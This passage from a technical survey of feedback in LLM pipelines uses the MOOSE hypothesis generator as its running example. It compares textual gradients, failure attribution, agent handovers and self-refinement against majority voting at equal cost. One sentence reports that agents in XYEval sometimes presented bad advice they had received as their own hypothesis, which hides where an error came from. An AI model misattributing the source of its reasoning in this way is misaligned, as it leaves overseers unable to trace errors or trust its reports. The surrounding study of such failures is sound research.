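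2. The second call reads the shopping list, the timetable and $f_3$, and writes $f_2$: buy ingredients for a side dish that does not need the oven.
3. The third call reads the menu, the shopping list and $f_2$, and writes $f_1$: replace the gratin with a salad.
4. The update step rewrites the menu, and $M_2$ and $M_3$ run again.

TextGrad needs at most one extra feedback call for each link. This chain has three links, running from menu to shopping list to timetable to verdict. If the pipeline rewrites only the menu, the round takes seven calls, compared with four for starting over. Three of the seven are for feedback, and the other four produce the new menu, shopping list, timetable and verdict.

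The example also shows how criticism can get lost. The oven has nothing to do with the shopping list, but feedback about the oven clash can reach the menu only through criticism of the list. If $f_2$ contained only the advice to buy less cheese, the third call would have no information about the oven. Giving $M_3$ the menu as an additional input would add a fourth link, from the menu to the timetable, and feedback about the oven would then go directly to the menu.

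TextGrad's own experiments provide little evidence about such chains. On difficult LeetCode programming problems, TextGrad raised GPT-4o's success rate from 23% to 36%, compared with 31% for Reflexion, an earlier feedback method. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51% to 55%. But in both cases TextGrad revised a solution it could evaluate directly, which is closer to present-feedback. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) wrote in *FLOWBOT* that, as far as they could tell, none of the TextGrad experiments passed criticism back through more than one layer.

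### Search tools, loops and new workflows

*LLM-AutoDiff* (Yin and Wang, 2025) extends the procedure beyond chains of language models to pipelines with ordinary code, repeated steps and long prompts. It uses the criticism to rewrite prompts, then tests the new prompts on examples with known answers before using them on new inputs.

A search tool or a piece of code has no prompt to rewrite, but criticism still has to reach the steps before it. If the tool or code has one input, LLM-AutoDiff passes the criticism back to that input unchanged. In MOOSE, for example, it would pass criticism of the fetched passages directly to the titles. If there are several inputs, a language model assigns each criticism to the input it concerns.

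A module may also run several times before the pipeline finishes, for instance to write a series of search queries. LLM-AutoDiff labels each criticism with the number of the call it refers to, so the model rewriting the prompt can distinguish a problem with the first query from a problem with the second. It also divides long prompts into parts, such as instructions, examples and the output format, and examines them together to identify which one caused an error.

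In a long pipeline, a developer can add a route that sends criticism directly from a late module to an early one. This fixes the oven problem, but the developer has to notice that the route is needed.

LLM-AutoDiff saves money by writing detailed criticism only for examples that the pipeline got wrong. If the pipeline gets 80% of 50 examples right, a random batch of four has about a 40% chance of containing no mistakes, and criticism of that batch would give the system nothing to correct. The system keeps a new prompt only if it improves results on the current batch and then on a larger validation set. MOOSE has no such check when it changes its titles, although it does keep the earlier hypotheses.

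Yin and Wang report better accuracy and lower training costs than earlier textual-gradient methods, including on pipelines with several searches. These comparisons test the whole system, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from tracing errors to the right module.

FlowBot passes criticism back one step at a time and can also add, remove or merge steps. Yu and colleagues tested its components on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. One version of the task gave the system a search tool, and the other supplied the relevant text. The figures are averages over five runs:

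| Version of FlowBot | With search tool | With text supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 72.80 | 80.19 |
| Criticism of all steps written at once | 71.13 | 76.51 |
| Whole workflow treated as a single step | 61.73 | 79.26 |
| Only the prompts of the first workflow improved | 60.07 | 72.06 |

Going back one step at a time gained 1.7 points over the alternative on one version and 3.7 on the other. Yu and colleagues call the step-by-step method crucial, which seems too strong for a 1.7-point gain. The alternative also rewrote all the prompts in one call, so the difference doesn't come from the criticism alone.

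In one case they describe, the question asked when a university was founded and identified it only by G. W. Leach, the captain of its basketball team in the early 1900s. The fourth step correctly extracted 1846, the founding year of Bucknell University. The fifth step, which was supposed to verify this answer, wrongly associated Leach with Kentucky, rejected 1846 and substituted 1865. The sixth step repeated 1865.

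According to the criticism of the sixth step, its format was fine and the error came from an earlier step. The criticism of the fifth step, a checker, correctly identified that step as the source, and the criticism of the fourth confirmed that 1846 was correct.

But the system had the correct answer throughout, so finding the faulty step mostly meant finding where 1846 disappeared. MOOSE has no correct hypothesis to trace in this way. The remedy was also less convincing than the diagnosis. One new instruction told the verifier to compare answers with common knowledge or authoritative sources, but the verifier had gone wrong by relying on a false memory over the passages in front of it. Yu and colleagues found most of the criticisms sensible but did not check them systematically, because nobody could verify each one by hand.

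### Improvement without correct blame

A pipeline can improve after feedback even if the feedback blames the wrong thing. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They used textual gradients to improve Claude 3.7 Sonnet's prompts for science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operations. In some runs, they replaced the correct answers in the evaluation with incorrect ones.

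Melcer and colleagues found that the wrong answers caused no significant drop in accuracy on any of the three tasks. We would expect a drop if criticism worked by tracing each error to its cause. The researchers think the criticism mostly led to general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short enough to finish, which helps whatever the correct answer is.

Passing the criticism back in stages made little difference either. Melcer and colleagues compared the usual method, criticising the answer and then the prompt, with asking once for a better prompt. The staged method was significantly better in one of six comparisons. Three of the six had only five runs per method, too few to detect any but a very large difference.

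One of the most successful prompts came from a mistake. In a liar puzzle, a model acting as critic labeled all three characters truthful, although there was not enough information to tell whether one of them was. This led to an instruction never to accept "unknown" as an answer. The instruction was wrong, but it raised the score because "unknown" was rarely the correct answer.

These experiments used single prompts, so they don't measure how well criticism finds the faulty module in a pipeline. But they mean a higher score is weak evidence that the criticism found the real fault. The MOOSE results are an extreme case, since a fixed rule raised novelty without any diagnosis.

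Checking the criticism itself might help. *TextualVerifier* (Situmorang, Krisnadhi and Wibisono, 2025) notes that TextGrad does not verify its own reasoning, and adds a module that splits a text into steps, writes several versions of each step and keeps the most common one. Using the module on the evaluations raised accuracy from 68.2% to 70.4%, or about nine more correct answers out of 412. Using it on the rewritten solutions instead lowered accuracy to 65.0%. As with the verifier in FlowBot, an extra check can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

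### How often models find the faulty step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. Three experts marked the earliest *decisive error* in each failure, meaning an error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success if the later steps had followed correctly from it.

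This definition is hard to apply because nobody reran the systems with the errors corrected, so the experts had to imagine the outcome. They spent 84 hours on the task and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) also notes that people often disagree about which step caused a failure. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore be reasonable alternatives.

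The best methods that Zhang and colleagues tried identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer, more capable models on the same task, using a set of short runs that average nine steps and a set of long runs that average 29.

| Model | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs | Right agent, short runs | Right agent, long runs |
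|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% | 61.9% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 67.9% |
| Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% | 57.1% | 67.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 82.1% |

Judging from the percentages, the long set appears to have contained only 28 runs, too few to rank the models reliably. But even on short runs, these models missed the decisive step about half the time.

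The figures for identifying the right agent are probably more relevant to past-feedback. A pipeline like MOOSE has only a few modules, and the feedback needs to reach the right one but doesn't necessarily need to identify exactly when the error occurred. Blaming the right agent in 57% to 82% of cases could be useful, as long as the pipeline keeps its earlier results in case the blame is wrong.

A common mistake is to blame the step where an error becomes visible. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes this as confusing symptoms with causes. In the dinner example, it would mean rewriting the timetable because the three dishes conflict there, even though no timetable could make the menu work.

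Showing the model a better-organized record helps a little. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) traces the final result backwards through the points where one agent hands work to another, and through numbers and phrases that recur in later steps. A language model then reads the connected steps in detail and the rest in outline. With this method, GLM-5.3-Flash identified the correct step in 46.7% of Zhang and colleagues' failures, compared with 39.1% when it read the full record.

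On a second collection of 1,140 runs, which average 156 steps, the best result was only 23.6%. The model had the correct answer to each task in the first collection but not in the second, which makes the second much harder and more like MOOSE's situation. But on the long runs, CoLFA used fewer than half as many tokens as giving the model the full record.

Models may contain more information about the faulty step than they put in their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of small open models. With Qwen 7B on short runs, a probe identified the faulty step 47.6% of the time, compared with at most 14.3% for the model's own answers. But the probes were trained on labelled failures, so they may have learned where the experts tended to place errors. The study did not test probes on any large model.

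Once the faulty step has been correctly identified, it still has to be repaired. Luo and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown that their method's results lead to successful repairs, which would require correcting the steps it identifies and running the systems again.

### When the downstream result is an experiment

All these loops rely on the pipeline's later steps being easy to rerun. Testing a chemistry hypothesis may take weeks in a laboratory, so the researcher can get only a few results and has to learn as much as possible from each one.

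In *MOOSE-Chem3*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how to use such results to decide what to test next. For each of 51 chemistry problems, they mixed one published hypothesis with 63 machine-written alternatives and counted how many experiments it took to reach the published one. Real experiments would have been too expensive, so a simulator scored each hypothesis by its similarity to the published answer. On 124 hypotheses with known laboratory results, the simulator's rankings closely matched the laboratory rankings.

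The method breaks the hypotheses into chemical components and groups components with similar functions. After each experiment, a language model analyses which components seem to have worked and uses that analysis to choose the next hypothesis. One result can therefore count for or against many untested hypotheses that share a component. The grouping partly solves the problem of assigning blame, because a component becomes more suspect each time it appears in a failure.

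| Method | Average number of experiments |
|---|---|
| Feedback with grouping and analysis | 15.2 |
| Feedback with analysis but no grouping | 28.0 |
| Feedback with neither | 35.6 |
| Random order | 32.0 |
| Language model's own ranking, no experiments | 33.3 |

Raw results did not help the language model (GPT-4o-mini) unless they were analyzed, and most of the benefit came from the grouping. The method also depended on reliable feedback. When Liu and colleagues heavily distorted the simulator, the average rose to 32.7 experiments, no better than random order.

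As in past-feedback, feedback from an experiment goes back to an earlier choice, but here it only changes the order in which the system tests a fixed set of hypotheses. The system doesn't rewrite the hypotheses, so if the right one is missing from the set, feedback can't produce it.

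## Future-feedback: passing reasons and suggestions to later steps

Future-feedback is meant to improve a module's first output by giving that module either the *reasons* behind an earlier module's output or *suggestions* from an extra module placed just before a difficult step. Present-feedback and past-feedback are criticisms of existing output.

### Reasons and suggestions in MOOSE

To pass on reasons, module $M_i$ writes a justification $r_i$ along with its output, and a later module $M_j$ reads both:

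$$(o_i, r_i) = M_i(x, o_1, \dots, o_{i-1}), \qquad o_j = M_j(x, o_1, \dots, o_{j-1}, r_i)$$

This requires a longer prompt for $M_i$ but no extra model call. In MOOSE, the background finder also outputs an explanation of why its background is worth studying, and the prompts for the title finder and the inspiration finder include this explanation. The title finder also outputs reasons for its choice of titles, which guide what the inspiration finder looks for in each passage.

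Suggestions need an extra module, which Yang and colleagues label $M_{j-0.5}$ because it runs just before $M_j$:

$$s = M_{j-0.5}(x, o_1, \dots, o_{j-1}), \qquad o_j = M_j(x, o_1, \dots, o_{j-1}, s)$$

In MOOSE, the hypothesis suggestor provides future-feedback. It reads the background and the inspirations and suggests ways to combine them, which takes one model call per set of inspirations.

The suggestor generated three suggestions for the blind boxes. One was that surprise triggers a stronger reward response in the brain, so buyers, especially young ones, spend more and stay loyal. Another was that a brand can stand out by encouraging customers to post about unboxing its products. The third, about firms that hesitate for lack of evidence, was not used.

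The proposer's draft merges the other two. Customers' posts and the idea of standing out from competitors come from one, and the young buyers and the pleasure of surprise come from the other. The proposer's main contribution was to turn advice for brands into a claim that customers' posts influence other people's purchases. This was useful because a hypothesis has to connect two variables, but the suggestor had already done most of the combining.

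### Feedback or feedforward?

An engineer would call this *feedforward*. A thermostat uses feedback because it measures the room's temperature and corrects the heating. A controller uses feedforward if it turns up the heating when the temperature outside drops, before the room has cooled.

Yang and colleagues group future-feedback with the other two kinds by purpose, describing all three as ways for language models to look back on hypotheses and improve them. Looking back fairly describes what a module does when it explains its own choice, but it fits the suggestor less well because no hypothesis exists when the suggestor runs.

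The difference matters because feedforward can't respond to a mistake that nobody anticipated. None of the three suggestions mentioned that disappointed customers might put buyers off, and MOOSE identified this problem only when its reality checker evaluated the draft. However, future-feedback needs no stopping rule, and it can't make a good draft worse because it comes before the draft is written.

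A plan written before an answer is a borderline case of future-feedback. If a separate module writes the plan and the solver can depart from it, the plan is future-feedback, like the suggestor's ideas. If one model writes the plan and the answer in a single reply, as in Plan-and-Solve prompting, the plan is not future-feedback because nothing passes between modules. If the later module only has to carry out the plan, the plan is an ordinary output, like the menu in the dinner example.

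A simple test is to delete the text and see whether the later module still has a complete task. The hypothesis proposer can work without suggestions, but a module that writes a shopping list for a menu needs the menu. A module that depends on a plan is also more exposed to the planner's mistakes. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, GPT-4o introduced an error as planner in 28.62% of cases on the LogiQA benchmark and 40.49% on AgiEval.

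Whether advice is future-feedback or present-feedback can also depend on when it is given. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to advise larger ones. In one design, the adviser writes its advice before the larger model answers, which is future-feedback. In the other, the adviser responds to the larger model's first attempt, which the larger model then revises, so the advice is present-feedback.

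### What the two forms added

GPT-4 gave these scores to MOOSE without past-feedback, averaged over the rounds of present-feedback:

| Model used in MOOSE | Future-feedback | Validness | Novelty | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | No | 3.907 | 3.081 | 3.859 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Yes | 3.955 | 3.226 | 3.953 |
| Claude 3 Opus | No | 3.967 | 3.392 | 3.939 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Yes | 3.926 | 3.694 | 3.966 |

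The main effect was on novelty, which rose by 0.15 with gpt-3.5-turbo and by 0.30 with Claude 3 Opus. To separate the two forms, Yang and colleagues removed each in turn from the full system, using gpt-3.5-turbo:

| Version | Validness | Novelty | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MOOSE | 3.916 | 3.390 | 3.931 |
| Without suggestions | 3.895 | 3.281 | 3.918 |
| Without reasons | 3.882 | 3.355 | 3.935 |

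Removing the suggestor lowered novelty by 0.109 points, about three times as much as removing the reasons did. The effect of removing the reasons, a few hundredths of a point, could easily be chance, because the hypotheses came from only 50 backgrounds and most were rewrites of one another.

The suggestor seems efficient compared with present-feedback. It takes one call, while present-feedback's first round of checking and rewriting takes four and raised GPT-4's novelty score by 0.085. Yang and colleagues also kept the instruction to combine the inspirations in the proposer's prompt whether or not it received suggestions, so that instruction can't explain the gain from suggestions.

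Length might again explain some of it. In the examples Yang and colleagues print, the hypothesis written without future-feedback has 40 words and the one with it has 102. The longer one describes part of its claim as "supported by empirical data and statistical analysis", although nobody had collected any data. One expert rated its novelty 3.5 and the shorter one's 3. The experts' average scores can't settle the question, because the paper is inconsistent about which hypotheses they rated.

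### Why reasons made the proposer less original

In MOOSE, the reasons go no further than the inspiration finder. When Yang and colleagues also gave them to the hypothesis proposer, the hypotheses became more valid but much less novel. (They report this as an observation and publish no scores for it.)

Their explanation is that each reason concerned only one background or one inspiration and described the research it could lead to. The proposer received all of this material but tended to follow one of these leads instead of looking for a new combination. Suppose the background finder had justified its choice by noting that suspense may bring buyers back. A proposer following this lead would write that suspense increases repeat purchases, which is plausible but not very new, and uses none of the six inspirations.

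The same reasons can still help the title finder, which narrows down a long list. A ready-made idea is riskier for the proposer, which has to go beyond the ideas earlier modules produced.

Yang and colleagues think the suggestor avoids this problem because it sees the background and all the inspirations together and offers only tentative ideas. But the blind-box draft took nearly all its content from the suggestions, so the proposer may have followed them just as closely. If so, the suggestor helped by giving the proposer better ideas to follow rather than by making it more independent.

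### When the writer knows more than the reader

The suggestor is the same model as the proposer and reads the same background and inspirations, so it can add reasoning but no new facts, just like a model that criticises its own output. The background finder's reasons can give the title finder new facts, because the background finder has read a whole passage and the title finder receives only an extract.

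In experiments by Asawa and colleagues, GPT-4o mini translated sentences from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, and scored 33.1 for similarity to the reference translations. With advice from an untrained model, it scored 33.2. Training the adviser on 200 examples raised the score to 45.8, presumably because the adviser had learned things about Kalamang that GPT-4o mini did not know. GPT-5 scored 46.2 without help, and the same trained adviser raised this only to 47.8.

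An untrained adviser can also do harm. In a tax task where the adviser read a first attempt, an untrained adviser lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%, while a trained one raised it to 76.8%. These figures are rough because the test used only 25 examples.

Equally well-informed models seem to gain little from each other's reasons. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) studies debates in which models read one another's arguments and then answer again, and reports that relevant arguments helped no more than irrelevant text. On hard exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.7% after debating and 66.7% after correcting its own answers without debate. Nobody has tested MOOSE with irrelevant text by giving its proposer suggestions about an unrelated product.

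The direction of the handover matters most when one model is clearly stronger. In *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026), one model started fixing a software problem and another finished it. The second model always received the edited files, along with the full record of the first model's work, a summary, or nothing else. The Claude pair was Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and the GPT pair was GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol. The table shows the share of problems solved.

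| What the second model received besides the files | Claude, weak to strong | GPT, weak to strong | Claude, strong to weak | GPT, strong to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 69.2% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Summary by the first model | 71.8% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 79.8% |
| Nothing | 72.4% | 79.7% | 60.9% | 75.4% |

A strong model did better without the weak model's record, and a weak model did better with the strong model's record. The largest difference was 12 points, when Sol took over from Luna. Each combination ran only once per problem, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons because the record also included commands and their results. Still, the result fits what happened in MOOSE, where the proposer did worse after receiving reasons from modules that had less information than it did.

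Between models of similar strength, a record of earlier work mainly saves effort. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a Qwen model during software tasks and had a successor model take over. When the successor was also Qwen, it solved 46.4% of the tasks from the files alone, 52.5% with the full record and 51.4% with a summary. The median number of steps fell from 99 with the files alone to 41 with the full record and 53 with the summary. The solve rate of Devstral, the weakest successor, rose more, from 34.3% with the files alone to 49.2% with the full record. The prompts told successors to treat the handover text as evidence to check, but KC and Budathoki still found cases where a successor relied on it too much.

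A model that receives reasoning may use it or just copy the answer from it. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave weak models increasingly long portions of a stronger model's reasoning about competition mathematics. Some of the weak models had to answer immediately, and 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the text had stated the answer. Others could continue the reasoning themselves, and 88% of their first correct answers came before that point. They could probably have solved some of these problems without help, since they scored between 16% and 46% alone. Unfinished reasoning can therefore help a model think, but reasons like MOOSE's, which name possible research topics, come close to giving the proposer a finished answer.

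### Reasons that carry mistakes

Later steps are also more likely to adopt a mistake when it comes with a convincing reason. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, asked chains of three models whether Taiwanese voters should recall certain officials. The first model also read ten social media comments, most of them in favour of recall. The researchers then measured how far the later models moved from the position they took based on the official evidence alone, on a scale from −1 to 1.

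| What each model passed on | Average shift in later models |
|---|---|
| Position, confidence and reason | 0.097 |
| Reason only | 0.067 |
| Position and confidence only | 0.021 |

Most of the influence came through the written reason. But a reason can also state a conclusion, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the conclusion. Either way, leaving out the reason removed most of the bias, and would presumably also remove most of the benefit of a good reason.

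Later modules can also invent reasons for an earlier error. In Singh and Pawar's example, one module gives a wrong figure for Boeing's costs, the next calculates an increase from it, and a third attributes the increase to supply-chain problems. By then, a reader sees a plausible explanation instead of a number to look up. In their experiment, the check after the first module caught 75.4% of the planted errors, while the check after the third caught 10.7%.

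Early notes can keep influencing models even after contrary evidence arrives. *Ask WhAI* (2025) describes this in a simulation where models playing doctors shared a patient's record. Hiding the early notes reduced the effect. *XYEval* (2026) found that agents that failed after receiving bad advice usually followed it almost immediately. Some later presented the advice as their own hypothesis, which would make the source of the error harder to trace.

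One precaution is to hide the reasons from the module that checks the work. *AutoResearch* (2026), a system for automated research, does this so that its critic judges the evidence afresh. The benefit may be small. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reviewers that saw only the finished work had an F1 score of 28.6% for finding errors, compared with 27.1% for reviewers that also saw the conversation that produced it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

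Another precaution is to let each writer see the original material. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games whose hidden rules fit into 300 characters. The study compared a chain of eight agents, each of which played one round and left a 300-character note for the next, with a single agent that played all eight rounds and remembered everything. Depending on the model, the chain lost between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from its memory.

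Liu then let each note's writer read the full record of all earlier rounds, while the next player still received only 300 characters. In the games with the largest losses, this recovered 70% to 82% of the loss, so most of it had come from writing summaries of summaries. MOOSE has a similar risk because its suggestor and proposer work from extracts chosen by earlier modules and never read the original web passages.

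## Refining and filtering compared at equal cost

Yang and colleagues designed MOOSE to improve on filtering, but they never tested it against a filter. They compared hypotheses refined through present-feedback with first drafts, and they compared the full system with a single prompt. In both comparisons, the refined version used more computation, so its higher scores could come from the feedback or from the extra calls.

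Producing a hypothesis with four rounds of present-feedback takes 17 model calls, not counting calls to the suggestor. With about as many calls, a filter could generate four drafts, have all three checkers judge each one, and keep the draft with the best verdicts. An *equal-budget comparison* like this gives both methods the same number of calls, tokens or operations. Researchers have run such comparisons on other tasks, with mixed results.

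### When a revision is worth its cost

Suppose first that a test reliably identifies good outputs, as unit tests roughly do for programs, and that a draft has just failed it. The pipeline can draw a fresh draft, which costs $c_s$ and succeeds with probability $p$, or revise the failed one, which costs $c_r$ and succeeds with probability $r$. If these probabilities stay constant, resampling needs $1/p$ attempts on average and revising needs $1/r$, so a success costs $c_s/p$ or $c_r/r$. Revising is cheaper when

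$$\frac{r}{c_r} > \frac{p}{c_s}$$

A revision usually takes two model calls, one to criticize the draft and one to rewrite it, while a fresh draft takes one. Revisions must then succeed more than twice as often as fresh drafts to produce more successful outputs from the same number of calls.

| Fresh draft succeeds ($p$) | Revision succeeds ($r$) | Calls per success, resampling | Calls per success, revising |
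|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| 5% | 20% | 20 | 10 |

In the first row, a revision is slightly more likely to succeed than a fresh draft, but resampling still takes much less compute. In the second row, revising is better because fresh drafts almost never work.

Refinement would have an easier threshold to meet in MOOSE, because checking a draft takes more calls than writing it. A fresh draft and a revision each take one call to write and three to check, so a revision only has to succeed more often than a fresh draft.

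The relevant $p$ is also lower than a model's overall success rate, because the choice between revising and drafting again comes up only after a failure. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and each attempt succeeds 90% of the time on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones. First drafts succeed half the time. Nine out of ten failures happen on hard tasks, so a second fresh draft succeeds only 18% of the time. A two-call revision with a 40% success rate averages 0.2 successes per call, which is well below the 0.5 for first drafts but slightly above the 0.18 for a fresh draft after a failure, which is the relevant comparison.

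The repair rate $r$ can also fall, because further repair attempts rarely fix a draft based on the wrong idea, as with GPT-4's code repair.

Refining has the largest advantage over filtering when an output has many parts that can go wrong separately. Suppose a model writes a set of eight rules and gets each one right 80% of the time. A fresh draft is entirely correct with probability $0.8^8$, or 17%, and at least one of five fresh drafts is correct 60% of the time. Now suppose criticism of the first draft shows exactly which rules are wrong, and the model rewrites only those, again with 80% success. Each rule is then right with probability 0.96, and the whole set is right with probability $0.96^8$, or 72%. One revision does better than four extra drafts because it keeps the rules that were already right.

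Without a test, the pipeline also revises good drafts, so revising helps only under the earlier condition, $(1-p)r > pd$, where $d$ is the chance that a rewrite spoils a good draft. For a model that is right 80% of the time and repairs 35% of its bad drafts, the left side is 0.07, so $d$ must be below 8.75%. If $d$ is 10%, revising lowers the model's success rate from 80% to 79%.

A draft and a two-call revision cost as much as three drafts and a majority vote. If every question has the same 80% chance of a correct answer and the drafts are independent, the vote is right at least 89.6% of the time. The revision would reach only 87% even if it never made a correct answer wrong. Gains from voting are smaller in practice because questions differ in difficulty, and in the extreme case where a model always gets the same 80% of questions right, voting doesn't improve accuracy at all.

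### Seven methods against a majority vote

In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested this on mathematics with three small Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters). The questions were 150 school word problems from GSM8K and 150 competition problems from MATH-500. Mirzaei generated 16 independent solutions to each question and used them to calculate how accurate a majority vote would be at different budgets. Mirzaei then compared each method with a majority vote that used the same number of generated tokens, counting those the method used for criticism.

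The seven methods were:

- a single step-by-step solution
- Plan-and-Solve, which asks for a plan first
- Self-Refine with three rounds of criticism and rewriting
- Reflexion, in which the model judges its own answer and tries again if it thinks the answer is wrong
- a forced version of Reflexion that always makes three more attempts
- best-of-8, in which the model picks the best of its own solutions
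- a debate between three copies of the model

The 7B model ran only four of these, which makes 36 comparisons in all. No method was significantly better than voting in any of them. In ten, a method was significantly worse, and all ten involved a model judging or rewriting its own work. Only two of the ten remained significant under a stricter correction for running 36 tests at once, so the consistent direction of the results is stronger evidence than any single gap. Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and best-of-8 all scored below voting in every setting.

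The results for Self-Refine show where the loss came from:

| Model and questions | Single solution | Self-Refine | Vote with the same tokens | Self-Refine minus vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% | −6.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% | −6.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% | −4.7 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% | −5.1 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% | −3.6 |
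| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% | −6.3 |

In five of the six settings, Self-Refine scored the same as a single solution but used about five or six times as many tokens. The rewriting either left the answers unchanged or made as many wrong as it corrected. Self-Refine therefore scored below voting mainly because voting made better use of the tokens, and only slightly because rewriting lowered accuracy. Forced Reflexion did a little worse. At 7B, it trailed voting by 5.5 points on GSM8K and 10.1 on MATH-500.

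Ordinary Reflexion looked better because the 1.5B model labeled its first answer correct on all 300 questions and so never retried. Its scores of 74.0% and 46.0% were respectable for the compute used, but they came from a single solution per question. The 3B model accepted its first answer on 77% of the GSM8K questions and 31% of the MATH-500 questions. Reflexion can therefore be a different procedure on different models, and readers could not see this from a table of final scores.

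Best-of-8 allowed a particularly clean test, because Mirzaei could count the answers in the same eight solutions that the model had chosen from:

| Model | GSM8K, model picks | GSM8K, counting | MATH-500, model picks | MATH-500, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 71.3% | 79.3% | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3B | 84.0% | 89.3% | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B | 90.7% | 92.7% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

Counting was up to 17.3 points better with the two smaller models. At 7B, the differences of 2.0 and 1.3 points were too small to distinguish from chance. Picking the best of eight is a form of filtering, so the study does not show that filtering beats refining in general. A small model's judgment of its own work was unreliable for both rewriting and choosing.

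The gap closed at 7B mostly because the model agreed with the majority more often. It overruled the majority on 8 of the 150 GSM8K questions and 24 of the MATH-500 questions. When exactly one of the two was right, it was the model only 20% of the time on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. These percentages come from very few questions, but they give little sign that the 7B model had learned when to overrule the vote.

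A limit of 1,024 generated tokens per call helped the vote by cutting off some long MATH-500 solutions. An unfinished solution counts as wrong, but a vote can succeed even if only some of its solutions finish. Mirzaei repeated the 7B analysis on the 109 MATH-500 questions that every method had finished. Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant, while best-of-8 went from 2.4 points behind the vote to a significant lead of 2.7 points. Dropping unfinished questions also removes many of the hardest ones, so neither analysis is clearly right. But the claim that nothing beats voting is less secure at 7B than the main results suggest.

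Mirzaei's token count, however, helped the methods that lost, because it excluded input tokens and self-criticism requires the model to reread its earlier work. When Mirzaei included input tokens for best-of-8, its deficit with the 1.5B model on GSM8K grew from 7.7 to 9.1 points.

All three models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, but some larger models show a similar pattern. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares voting over independent solutions with sequential attempts, in which the model sees its earlier work and a prompt to continue. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics contest, voting did better with two 14B models and with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

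*CoRefine* (2026) is a partial counterexample. It uses the model's confidence to decide whether to make another attempt, and averaged between 1.4 and 4.8 attempts depending on the limit. With a limit of 20, it used 2 to 15 million tokens, compared with 15 to 17.5 million for methods that included majority voting. Much of this difference comes from using fewer tokens on easy questions, whereas majority voting always used its full number of solutions. A vote that stopped once enough answers agreed would be a fairer comparison.

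### One long attempt or ten short ones

The UK's AI Security Institute studied stronger models in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026). It tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026, comparing one attempt that could use the whole token budget with ten independent attempts that each got a tenth of it. The budgets ranged from 5 to 30 million tokens per task.

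| Benchmark | Type of task | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | Work on a command line | 65.7% | 72.0% |

Ten attempts did better on average than one on all five benchmarks, but the gain was large only on the two where the models answered questions without tools. The other three need many steps per attempt, so an attempt given a tenth of the budget may run out before the model makes progress. On those benchmarks, ten attempts overtook one only when the total budget was close to its maximum.

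The gain from parallel attempts was smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one, as did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. This suggests that newer models make better use of a long attempt. The gain is also smaller because a model that usually succeeds the first time has fewer failures for other attempts to fix. The trend is based on six models, and the FrontierMath results on only 12 problems.

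A model that gains from working longer on a single attempt won't necessarily gain from a feedback loop like MOOSE's. In a long attempt, one model controls how it uses its tokens. It may think for longer, run a program, test part of an answer, revise it, or start again, so a single attempt can contain both refining and resampling. In MOOSE, the proposer has to rewrite every draft, whether or not the criticism is good.

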